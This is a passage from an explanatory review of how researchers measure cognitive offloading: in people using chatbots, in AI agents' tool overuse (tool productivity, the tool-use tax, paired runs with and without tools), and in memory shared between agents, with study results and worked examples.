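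Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may be used to a tool that highlights suspicious spots and look less carefully on the days it is missing. Hospitals could distinguish inattention from lost skill by withdrawing the tool for several weeks. If the detection rate recovered within days, the cause was probably inattention, whereas a slow recovery or a need for retraining would suggest lost skill.

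*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much larger population, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a separate placement test, college students also became faster at word problems, but only when they were unsupervised.

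The platform also gave some students randomly chosen questions on material they had covered earlier. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students used AI.

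These records include a delay and an unaided test, but they compare kinds of problem, and nobody recorded which students used AI. The students of 2025 are also different people from those of 2020. The data suggest that students as a group now retain less of what a chatbot can do for them, but the data cannot show how one student's offloading in one session affected that student's next session.

### How one session could shape the next

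Missed practice is the simplest way for an effect to build up across sessions. Suppose a session adds 10 points to a person's skill if they do all the work, and proportionally less if they hand some to an AI. Between sessions, everyone loses 4 points through forgetting. Ana and Ben both start at 50. Ana hands over 20% of the work, so she gains 8 points each session and then loses 4. Ben hands over 80%, so he gains 2 and then loses 4. After one session Ana is 6 points ahead, but by the start of the sixth she has 70 points and Ben has 40, although neither has changed how they use the AI.

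The gap would grow faster if Ben reacted to his falling scores by handing more work to AI. Choudhuri and colleagues proposed a cycle like this after surveying 299 STEM students. In this cycle, as described in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), repeated delegation weakens students' ability to work independently, which makes them rely on AI more. A survey can suggest such a cycle, but researchers would need to follow people over time to test it.

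Lower confidence could drive the second half of the cycle, since less confident people set more reminders in Boldt and Gilbert's experiment. But AI does not always lower confidence. People who overestimate what they have learned, as users of the standard chatbot did in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, might offload just as much the next day without noticing a problem.

Habit could have the same result without any change in ability or confidence. Someone who has opened a chatbot at the start of the last twenty assignments may open it for the next before reading the question. In Yu and colleagues' companion paper, people chose AI more often after two tasks with it, but they did all their tasks in one session, so the preference may have faded by the next day. To find out, researchers could invite people back, let them choose whether to use AI, and record how long they work before sending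 their first prompt.

*Cognitive Debt* models mathematically how one period affects later ones. Each person has an unaided ability, *k*, and in every period chooses what fraction of the demanding steps to hand to AI, *a*, and how much deliberate practice to do without it, *x*. The model also includes a debt, *b*, which is the work the person produced with AI but could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Someone who uses AI only as a tutor, and still does the reasoning, has *a* = 0. The model consists of assumptions and is not evidence, but it is a useful guide to what a long study should record. An unaided test estimates *k*, and something like the offloading score could estimate *a*. Few researchers measure practice, *x*, although it could determine whether Ben ever catches up.

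The cycle is not inevitable. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the AI's drafts. If so, the tool could widen the gap between experienced people and beginners.

### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues' review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities, which people often conflate when they worry about AI and intelligence. *Skills* are learned behaviours, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. *Basic cognitive abilities* are general capacities that many skills depend on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention.

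Some researchers expect people who offload a skill completely to learn it less well or gradually lose it, because skills depend on practice. They think basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main evidence is research on cognitive training, where people who practise a memory exercise get better at that exercise but improve little at anything else. They argue that if months of training barely change a basic ability, offloading may not change it much either.

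The argument has a gap, because an ability that is hard to improve may still be possible to weaken. Someone who eats enough fruit gains nothing from extra vitamin C but would become ill with no vitamin C at all. Similarly, everyday life may already exercise working memory so much that training adds nothing, while years with much less exercise could do harm. However, chatbots take over only part of a person's thinking. Someone who has AI write every report still has to follow conversations, cook dinner and find the way home, all of which use memory and attention.

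Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether offloading for decades or in early childhood might have a similar influence. They write that it is "far too early" to know the long-term effects.

A lower score on a fractions test is evidence about someone's skill with fractions, and maybe with related mathematics. To find out whether AI use weakens working memory, researchers would need to test working memory separately in several sessions, for example by asking people to repeat lists of digits backwards. None of the experiments above found a lasting loss in a basic ability.

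### Assistants that remember earlier chats

Some assistants can now draw on a user's earlier conversations, which makes it harder to treat sessions as separate. When a person returns to a project after a few days, the assistant may already have information about the project, the decisions made so far and the kind of answer the person likes. Bergh and Vassar avoided this problem by giving each student a separate ChatGPT account with the memory feature turned off.

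Suppose Leila plans a research report with a chatbot on Monday. On Thursday she types "write the next section", and the chatbot follows Monday's plan. Someone who reads only Thursday's transcript might conclude that she left all the planning to the AI, when she may have done most of it herself on Monday. If the chatbot instead made the plan on Monday and she only edits its sentences on Thursday, Thursday's transcript would make her look more independent than she was.

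A chatbot's memory also changes what an unaided test removes. If researchers take the chatbot away on Thursday, Leila loses both its help with writing and the only record of her plan. She might do badly because she doesn't have the plan, even if her skills haven't declined. Researchers could give her a printed copy of the plan before the test, or use a new task that the stored information wouldn't help with.

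Both the user and the assistant may change over several sessions. By the fourth session, for example, the assistant may have adapted to a user's preference for finished text over suggestions, and offer finished text before she asks. She could then offload more because the assistant behaves differently, even if her skill, confidence and habits are the same as in the first session.

Turning off the assistant's memory makes sessions easier to compare but less like ordinary use. A long study would do better to turn memory on for a random half of the people with AI, save a copy of what the assistant has stored at the start of every session, and test everyone on new tasks without the assistant. If people who had memory turned on offloaded more each week but did as well on these tests as those without it, the feature would have changed how they work without making them less able to work alone.

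## How can an AI agent's reliance on outside tools be measured?

An AI agent can make a *tool call*, a request to an outside program, for work it could have done itself. A model that can work out 23 × 17 may still send the problem to a calculator, and one that has learned the capital of Australia may still search the web for it. Researchers can measure unnecessary tool calls more directly than offloading by people, because they can run a model on the same problem hundreds of times, with and without the tool, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Padmakumar and colleagues, by contrast, had to estimate how a programmer would have worked without AI.

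### Tool overuse and tool productivity

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) called this behaviour "cognitive offloading" in *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (originally titled *OTC: Optimal Tool Calls via Reinforcement Learning*), citing Risko and Gilbert's review. Other researchers have adopted the term, often with a narrower meaning than it has in psychology. For Risko and Gilbert, a shopper who writes a list is offloading whether or not they could have remembered the items. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the term only to tool calls that a model did not need, either because it could answer alone or because fewer calls would have been enough. A search for today's weather would not count, because the model needs it. This narrower idea is closer to overreliance, and *tool overuse* is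 a clearer name for it.

Wang and colleagues studied models that learn to use a search engine or a Python interpreter through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An existing method, Search-R1, rewards the final answer only, so an extra search costs the model nothing. Wang and colleagues instead give a correct answer less reward if the model made more calls than it needed. They measure the result with *tool productivity*:

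tool productivity = number of correct answers / number of tool calls

On a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1 answered 44.9% correctly and made 3.28 searches per question, so its productivity was 0.449 / 3.28 = 0.14 correct answers per search. The same kind of model trained with the new reward answered 44.6% correctly with 1.04 searches per question, which gives a productivity of 0.43. The first model made about three times as many searches, but its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher.

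Productivity can also rise when a model becomes less accurate. In the same experiment, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, but its productivity rose by 51% because it searched less. Chen and colleagues later compared several training methods on questions that need more than one search. For one model, Wang and colleagues' method gave the highest productivity but an accuracy of only 41.3%, compared with 46.8% for Chen and colleagues' own method.

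Productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call, becomes unstable when calls are rare. In *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026), a training method cut a model's calls on school mathematics problems from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. Productivity therefore rose 42-fold, from about 1.1 to 46, although accuracy rose by only 1.8 percentage points. For a model that makes no calls, productivity is undefined. Reporting accuracy and calls separately avoids these problems.

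Wang and colleagues also assume that every question has an optimal number of calls for a given model, the fewest it needs to answer correctly. They estimate this number from the model's own successful attempts, so a model that guesses correctly once without searching and is wrong the next nine times would have an estimated optimum of zero. *CARE-PO* (2026) adds that the estimate drifts during training because the model that supplies the attempts keeps changing. It also points out that researchers mostly count calls over a whole run and seldom identify which were redundant.

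### Comparing tool use with unaided ability

A better way to identify unnecessary calls is to first measure how well the model does alone. Suppose a model solves a problem in 95 of 100 runs without a calculator, then uses a calculator in 80 of the next 100 runs, when one is available. Most of those calls were probably unnecessary. If the model had solved the problem in only 5 of the first 100 runs, the same 80 calls would look sensible. The optimal-reminders task similarly compares what each person can do with and without reminders.

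More runs give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate on a problem is 40%, the model will succeed in at least four of eight runs about 41% of the time. With 1,024 runs, the estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used this method on 16 models in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They accessed six through the developers' online services: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6. The other ten were smaller open models, four of them specially trained to use tools. Each model first attempted 1,319 school mathematics problems eight times each without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least half of these runs, and as hard otherwise. Each model then attempted every problem eight more times with a Python interpreter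 that it could use or ignore.

The six leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls on easy problems and 0.58 on hard ones, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that models cannot tell when they need a tool. However, the models differed: GPT-5.2 made twice as many calls on hard problems (0.20 compared with 0.10), while Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer. The hard problems may also be a poor test. Only 59 of the 1,319 problems were hard for GPT-5.2, and when a strong model repeatedly fails a school problem, the cause may be ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, which Python cannot fix. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, the six models averaged 1.22 calls on easy problems and 1.81 on hard ones, so they did adjust somewhat.

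Zeng and colleagues also measured unaided ability more precisely for some models by running each problem 1,024 times. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, it often made no call at all. Counting only unnecessary calls would miss this second mistake, just as an average can hide people who use too few reminders.

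The paper's results for the same model vary widely between tables. In one, Qwen3-8B makes about 0.6 tool calls per school problem and solves about 95% of the problems, while in another it makes 2.2 calls and solves 86%. Different test settings may explain this. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the way earlier messages reach the model. A measured rate of tool overuse therefore describes a model in a particular setting.

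Web searches are harder to judge because researchers have to decide whether a model already knew enough. *The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,500 requests for information and compared their decisions about whether to search with experts' decisions. The rate of unnecessary searches ranged from 24.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The rate at which models used false information they had retrieved ranged from 28.0% to 67.7%. Like the rate at which people accept errors planted in an AI's output, this second rate measures how well a model checks what it receives rather than how much work it hands over.

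### Did the tool make easy problems harder?

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, access to Python raised the six leading models' average accuracy on hard school problems from 16.4% to 46.0%, but lowered it on easy ones from 93.2% to 86.4%. The drop is surprising, since the models could have ignored the tool.

The way the researchers chose the easy problems may exaggerate the fall. They used the same eight runs to classify each problem and to calculate the score without tools, so some problems counted as easy because the model had been lucky. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of solving each of many problems. Those it solves at least four times out of eight will average 61%, and the rest 31%. If the model attempts all of them again, with no tool and no change in ability, both groups will average about 50%. The "easy" group will seem to have fallen by 11 points and the "hard" group to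 have gained 19.

Recombining the two groups removes this problem. Each model's accuracy on the full set is the average of its published scores on the easy and hard problems, weighted by the number of problems in each group.

| Model | Easy problems, no tool | Easy problems, tool available | All problems, no tool | All problems, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
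| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.0% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 36.4% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 79.7% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 87.2% |

Five of the six models did worse overall when the tool was available, by 2 to 10 points. Chance cannot explain this, so the harm seems real, although for some models it is much smaller than the scores on easy problems suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, but its score without tools is less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model. That low score is more likely due to a fault in the test, such as software that failed to recognise its answers, than to a real inability to do school mathematics.

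The tool calls cannot account for all of the changes in accuracy. GLM-4.6 averaged only 0.10 calls per hard school problem, so at most 10% of its runs included a call. Those calls could have raised accuracy by at most 10 points, but it rose by 28. On easy AIME problems, the same model averaged 0.07 calls per problem and its accuracy fell by 16 points. Chance in the choice of problems may explain part of the remainder. A model may also work differently when its instructions describe a tool, even if it never uses the tool.

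### The tool-use tax

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested this possibility by adding one part of the tool system at a time. They gave three models school mathematics problems, most with irrelevant or confusing text added, under four conditions. In the first, the model reasoned without tools. In the second, it had to follow the format for tool calls but had no tool. In the third, it could make calls but got no useful reply. In the fourth, it had a working calculator.

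| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 90.7% | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| Tool-call format only | 86.8% | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| Calls that return nothing useful | 48.8% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.1% |

Every model did best without tools. Zhang and colleagues call the harm done by the format and the calling procedure the *tool-use tax*. For GPT-4.1-mini, the format lowered the score by 4 points and the procedure lowered it by 38, while the working calculator raised it by only 28.

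The division into stages is less convincing than the total. A useless reply to a calculator call may confuse the model in a way that a working calculator would not. If so, the third condition exaggerates both how much the procedure hurts performance and how much the tool helps. The comparison between the first and last rows does not have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the original problems suggest that the distracting text does not cause the gap, contrary to their explanation. Without any added text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% alone and 75.4% with the calculator. That 18-point gap is larger than its 14-point gap across all versions, and the other two models also had larger gaps on the original problems. The task seems to matter more, since the gap was only 0.6 to 2.5 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles.

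Comparing a working tool with a useless one can make a model look far more dependent on the tool than it is. The researchers found 780 problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with a working calculator but not with a useless one, yet it had solved 744 of them (95%) in the condition without tools.

### Pairing runs with and without the tool

During training, Chen and colleagues have the model attempt each question several times with a search engine and several times without, then use the results to sort the questions into four groups.

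| | Correct with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without the tool** | Tool unnecessary | Tool harmful |
| **Wrong without the tool** | Tool needed | Tool insufficient |

The pairs show where using a tool leads to a wrong answer as well as where it is unnecessary. For instance, a model may name a novel's author correctly without searching, but give the name of the film's screenwriter after a search. Chen and colleagues' method, AKBE, then trains the model on its own best attempts. If the model needed the tool, they choose the correct attempt with the fewest calls. Otherwise, they choose an attempt without the tool. For one model with 4 billion parameters, AKBE raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points over Search-R1 on seven sets of questions, with 18% fewer calls. The gain in accuracy suggests that some of the earlier calls had led to wrong answers.

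The groups are based on a generous definition of "correct", because one success is enough. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly without the tool has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it does, the question counts as one that didn't require the tool, even though the model would usually fail without it. This may be acceptable in training, where the researchers repeat the comparison as the model changes. The share of successful attempts would be a more accurate measure of overreliance.

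### Taking the tool away

Fang and Sun measured how well a model performs without tools, which resembles giving a person an unaided test at the end of a session. Their training method, AdaTIR, penalises tool calls only when the model answers correctly, and only on problems it solves in more than 20% of its attempts. With tools forbidden, the AdaTIR model scored 4.8 points higher on the 2024 AIME than a model trained without the penalty. Fang and Sun take this as evidence that the AdaTIR model had learned to do more of the reasoning itself.

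The evidence is suggestive but limited. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 4.8 points is about one and a half problems. The 7-billion-parameter model was also 3.3 points ahead when both models could use tools, so it may simply have been somewhat better at mathematics. To measure dependence, researchers should compare how far each model's score falls when they remove the tool. If one model's score falls 12 points, from 37% to 25%, and another's falls 14 points, from 34% to 20%, the second depends on the tool slightly more.

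How researchers remove the tool may also affect the result. In Fang and Sun's test, the software blocked the model's tool calls. A model with a strong tendency to call Python might waste part of its answer on blocked calls, even if it could have solved the problem by reasoning. Liu and colleagues' experiments on people had a similar difficulty, because participants lost their assistant without warning. With a model, researchers can easily check for this effect by rerunning the test with instructions that never mention a tool.

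### The reasoning behind correct answers

A model may also reach the right answer while skipping most of the reasoning the problem was meant to require. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) gives an example in which a model without tools derives the smallest value of an expression step by step. With Python, the same model tries many numbers and reports the smallest result. The answer is correct, but the search does not prove that no smaller value exists.

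The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 of them. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% without Python to 43.3% with it. They then considered only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without Python and chose the one with fewer reasoning errors. The researchers also calculated a *miss rate*, the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution left out.

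On average, GPT-5 chose the solution without Python as the better one 52.4% of the time, and the miss rate was 46.2% without Python and 48.8% with it. These differences are small and don't hold for every model. GPT-5 chose Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python 58.6% of the time, although that model used Python on nearly every problem. The paper's statement that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" is therefore too strong. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference can also raise the miss rate. Python may also have allowed models to solve harder problems they would otherwise have got wrong, and correct solutions to hard problems may leave out more steps.

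Solutions with more tool calls tended to compare worse with the same model's unaided work. This could mean that heavy use of Python replaces reasoning, but models may also make more calls on problems that suit trial and error. The researchers also read 70 solutions that their other measures had flagged and found that 54.3% used Python in place of necessary reasoning. Because of how these solutions were selected, this figure does not estimate how common the behaviour is overall.

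This measure is useful because a count of tool calls doesn't show what each call was for. A model might make one call to check a finished proof, or one call to search for the answer instead of writing the proof. The order of events can help separate these cases, as it did in the LMU Munich fractions experiment, where the classifier recorded who stated each number first. If a model writes down 391 and then asks Python for 23 × 17, it has done the multiplication itself and used Python to check it.

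### When frequent calls make sense

A call can be worthwhile even when a model would probably be right without it. Zeng and colleagues set out the condition, which in simplified form is:

(chance of success with the tool − chance of success alone) × value of a correct answer > extra cost of the call

Suppose a model adds up invoices correctly 97% of the time alone and 99.5% of the time with a calculator. If a wrong total costs $20 to fix, each call to the calculator saves an average of 0.025 × $20 = 50 cents. A call that costs a tenth of a cent is worth it, although a researcher who looked only at the 97% would call it tool overuse.

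The 50% threshold for easy problems is even harder to defend by this standard. A model that solves a problem alone 60% of the time is wrong in 40 of 100 runs. Using Python would prevent 35 of those errors if it raised the success rate to 95%. The threshold sorts problems by how often the model solves them without tools, but it does not show which tool calls were mistakes.

Searching can have other benefits that a test with fixed answers doesn't measure. A model may have learned who led a company last year, and a search will show whether that person still does. A search may also find a source the user can check. Someone who asks an agent for current prices would reasonably want it to look them up every time, even if its memory is usually right.

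But a call that doesn't improve accuracy fails the test above, however few resources it uses. In Zeng and colleagues' data, most of the leading models did worse when Python was available, and Zhang and colleagues' models did much worse with a calculator. After Zeng and colleagues trained ReTool-32B further, it made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about 3 points.

Zeng and colleagues explain tool overuse partly as an "epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they know. This resembles the underconfidence that leads some people to set too many reminders. But a call does not show that a model lacks confidence. Their formula implies that if calls are free, even a tiny improvement makes one worthwhile. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model how likely it is to be right, then vary a stated price for each call. A model that judges its ability accurately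 but ignores the price has a different problem from one that wrongly expects to fail.

### Where lasting dependence comes from

A person who uses a calculator all day misses a day's practice, but an AI agent could send 500 sums to a calculator in one session and be just as good at arithmetic in the next. This is because the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. Earlier tool calls may encourage more calls while they remain in the agent's context, but that influence ends when the context is cleared, unless the agent has saved notes for itself or other agents.

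Lasting dependence on tools must therefore arise in training. Zeng and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and its tool calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. When they continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, the model averaged 1.7 calls across three problem sets, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and its average accuracy was 1.1 points lower. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy was 0.9 points higher.

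Rewarding only correct answers does not always increase tool use. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use tools for working with images, and the model's tool calls fell from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the model learned to be selective, but the model could also have learned that the tools seldom helped.

The effect of a model's size is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that their larger Search-R1 model searched more than the smaller one and suggested that the problem grows with size, but Zeng and colleagues found that tool use rose fastest in their smallest model. The two teams used different tools and tasks, and each tested only two or three sizes.

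A model that calls tools more often may still be able to work without them, so an increase in calls alone does not show that it has lost ability. Researchers can check by testing the model without tools before and after training. Zeng and colleagues' counts of easy problems allow a rough version of this comparison. Without tools, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 9 of 60 AIME problems at least half the time, while ReTool-7B, the version trained to use Python, could solve only one. On school problems, the number fell from 1,234 to 1,195 out of 1,319. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the counts hardly changed, going from 11 to 10 on AIME problems and from 1,274 to 1,270 on school problems.

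The 7-billion-parameter model may therefore have become worse at working alone, which would be the closest equivalent to deskilling. But the cause could be something else about the additional training, or the trained model may handle instructions badly when it has no tool. Researchers could test this, as they cannot with people, by training two identical copies of a model on the same problems and giving only one of them Python. If only that copy became worse at solving problems alone, access to the tool during training would be the cause.

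## Why is measuring offloading different from measuring memory shared between agents?

AI agents that work on the same project can leave notes for each other. A test of this shared memory shows whether information survived and whether another agent found it. To measure offloading, researchers need to know who did the thinking and what would have happened without the note. The two tests may look alike because an agent that finds an answer in a note can skip working it out again, much as it can skip arithmetic by calling a calculator.

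### How agents share memory

Suppose an agent tests a shop's website on Monday, discovers that payments fail when a customer's address contains an accented letter, and saves this finding in a database. On Tuesday, a second agent has to repair the payment page and searches the database for payment errors. The search adds Monday's record to the text the second agent is working from, so it starts with the address field instead of testing everything again.

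In *inter-agent memory*, one agent writes a record, a store keeps it, and another agent retrieves it and acts on it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) defines a record by five things: the agent that wrote it, its content, who may see it, its place in time, and where the information came from. The records a search should return therefore depend on who is asking as well as on the question.

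With inter-agent memory, the reader did not do the original work and may not know how the writer reached a conclusion or whether it is still true. This kind of memory differs from an agent's working context, which disappears at a reset, and from its own long-term memory, which survives a reset but serves only that agent's later sessions.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) reviews how developers move work out of a model and into lasting structures around it, including stored memory, reusable instructions for common tasks, and standard formats for dealing with tools and other agents. Stored memory can hold the state of an unfinished task, a history of past attempts, general knowledge, or facts about particular users. When several agents share it, developers also have to set permissions and resolve conflicts between records. The term "externalization" is useful to people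 who build agents but too broad for measurement, because it covers both storing information and taking over reasoning.

### How researchers test shared memory

A full test of shared memory would check whether an agent retrieves the right record, whether the record is still accurate, whether only permitted agents can see it, and whether it improves later work. Most studies cover only some of these.

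Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a memory service they had built and deployed. One agent wrote 40 facts for its group, and three other members searched for each fact. They found the right record in 117 of 120 searches. Two agents from outside the group ran 80 searches for the same facts and found none.

The service did worse in a separate test of access. Of 164 searches, 72 returned a record that the searching agent should not have seen, and 4 of 28 missed a record that it should have found. An agent could also open another group's record if it had the record's identification number. The operators fixed this fault the next day, and 36 further attempts to open records this way all failed. One test without leaks is therefore weak evidence that a store keeps its records private.

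Strict access rules can also make a memory less useful. *GateMem* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which many people share one assistant's memory, for example in a hospital. Using GPT-5.4 and a simple search of earlier messages, the assistant gave satisfactory answers to 64.8% of legitimate medical questions and mishandled 25.0% of the questions where it should have withheld something. When the search also took account of who was asking, the share of mishandled questions fell to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions answered satisfactorily fell to 37.1%.

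A search can also return a record that is no longer true. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of contradictory records, such as two different regions for the same billing service. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both records, it marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 records as duplicates before comparing them. Repetitive test sentences caused some of these rejections, but others were probably real corrections that changed only a word or two. If a correction was rejected, an agent that later searched for the region could easily find a record, but it might be outdated.

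None of these results shows whether shared records improve anyone's work. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents problems they could not solve alone. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic problems and a store that their instructions described as part of their own workspace. Two of the four needed the same final answer, but each could work out only half of it. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second the digits of 659838, which gives 39. The answer was 34 × 39 = 1,326. Nobody told the agents that other agents existed or that they shared the store.

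With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent had a private store instead and the instructions stayed the same, the pair never succeeded. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private ones. This is strong evidence that the shared records caused the success.

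Counting how often agents read each other's records would have been less informative. In a version with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read another agent's value in 17 of 50 runs, but no pair succeeded. Most of these reads were accidents. An agent would save a number under a name such as "calc", another would save a different number under the same name, and the first would get that number when it looked up its own.

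*AIM* (2026), which proposes a memory system for groups of agents and users, reports that no existing benchmark tests whether a system separates private from shared memories, keeps memory consistent across sessions, or protects records when several agents change them at once. Margalit and colleagues tested their own service on contradictory records written at the same moment, but they tested no other service, so their results cannot show how it compares.

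### The two problems side by side

| | Inter-agent memory | Cognitive offloading |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Did the information survive, and did the right agent find it? | Who did the thinking, and what would have happened without the aid? |
| **Unit** | A stored record or an attempt to retrieve one | A step, problem or decision in a task |
| **Comparison** | What one agent retrieved and what another had stored | Work with the aid and work without it |
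| **Time span** | From writing a record to using it, often in different sessions | Usually the session in which someone uses the aid |

To score retrieval, researchers need to know what the first agent wrote and which record the second should find, but not whether the second agent could have done the work itself. That is the main thing they need to know to measure offloading. They can find out by running the second agent on the same problem with an empty store, as in tests of tool overuse.

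Two models might both retrieve a stored answer in every run, even if one would usually have solved the problem without it and the other would usually have failed. They would get the same memory score, although the first model rarely needed the help.

Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment also compares runs with and without shared records, but it measures whether the agents succeed. An agent that copies a complete answer from the records would count as successful, and so would one that takes a single number from them and does the rest of the calculation itself. Researchers would need to examine each agent's steps to tell the two apart.

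### One note, four cases

Suppose agent A adds up a company's travel receipts for March, gets $48,200 and saves the total in a note. Agent B is writing a report on March spending and needs the same figure. B may or may not read A's note, and may or may not have the receipts.

| | B has the receipts | B does not have the receipts |
|---|---|---|
| **B reads the note** | B can use A's total instead of doing the addition | B gets a figure that it had no way to work out |
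| **B does not read the note** | B adds up the receipts itself | B leaves the figure out or guesses |

A retrieval test gives B full marks whenever it reads the note. If B has the receipts and copies the total, it has offloaded the addition. If B has no receipts, it depends on the note completely, but the note has not saved it any reasoning, because no amount of reasoning would have produced the total. (The case is less clear if B has the receipts but is bad at arithmetic. A's note then replaces an attempt that would probably have failed.)

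If B never reads the note, it fails the retrieval test. If it has the receipts, it does all the work itself and may still write a correct report. Without the receipts, failing to read the note leaves a gap in the report.

Offloading can also be low when the memory score is perfect and B has everything it needs. B might add up the receipts first and open A's note only to check the result. Something similar happened in one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, where two agents with separate problems saved their answers under the same name. The second agent's answer, 77, replaced the first agent's answer, 52. When the first agent looked up its answer, retrieval worked as designed and returned the current value, 77. The agent wrote that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and relied on its own calculation instead, submitting 52, the right answer to its own problem.

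The pairs in that experiment resemble B without the receipts. They also show that an agent may rarely read shared notes and still need them. Without the request to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's records fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50. Each agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and none listed its contents again after its partner had written to it. Almost all the pairs then failed, so the low rate of reading did not mean that the agents could do without the notes.

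The experiment does not measure how often an agent copies an answer to a problem it could have solved. Researchers could measure this by choosing problems a model normally solves and placing an answer in the store for a random half of the runs. Some of these answers would have to be wrong, like the planted errors in experiments on people. If accuracy fell from 95% with an empty store to 60% with a wrong answer, the stored answer must have changed the outcome in at least 35% of runs. Measuring how often the model copies correct answers would require a different method, such as counting how many of the usual calculation steps it still carried out.

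B could also offload the addition without any stored memory, by sending the receipts to a calculator. If nothing saves the result, it disappears when B's session ends, so a memory test would not detect the offloading. Similarly, a person can have a chatbot write an entire essay with its memory feature off.

### Where the two problems meet

Looking something up instead of remembering it is a form of offloading. Zhou and colleagues argue that stored memory, like a shopping list, replaces recalling information with the easier task of recognising it. But agent B did not have A's total before reading the note, so it had nothing to recall. It could either read the note or do the addition.

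How much reasoning a note replaces depends on its content. If a note gives the location of the receipts, B doesn't have to search for them. If it also contains the total, B doesn't have to add them up, and if it is a finished paragraph about March spending, B doesn't have to write one either. Researchers could label stored records as guidance, intermediate results or complete answers, much as the LMU Munich team labelled requests for help with fractions. The numbers 34 and 39 in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment would be intermediate results, because each agent still had to multiply them.

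Stored notes can also carry reliance from one session into the next. An agent that has saved a tool's result can reuse it after every reset, without solving the problem or calling the tool again. If an agent saves a general instruction, such as "always search the web for company names", every agent that reads it may start searching for names it already knows. Errors can spread this way too. Zhou and colleagues warn that a false record can lead to a faulty reusable instruction, and that agents that follow the instruction then produce more misleading records.

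Agents' dependence on shared memory lies in the stored notes, because the models themselves have not changed. Researchers can measure it by running the same tasks with the notes and then without them. Lasting effects on people are harder to isolate, because removing the notes does not undo a habit or restore a skill.

### When notes for an AI create more work
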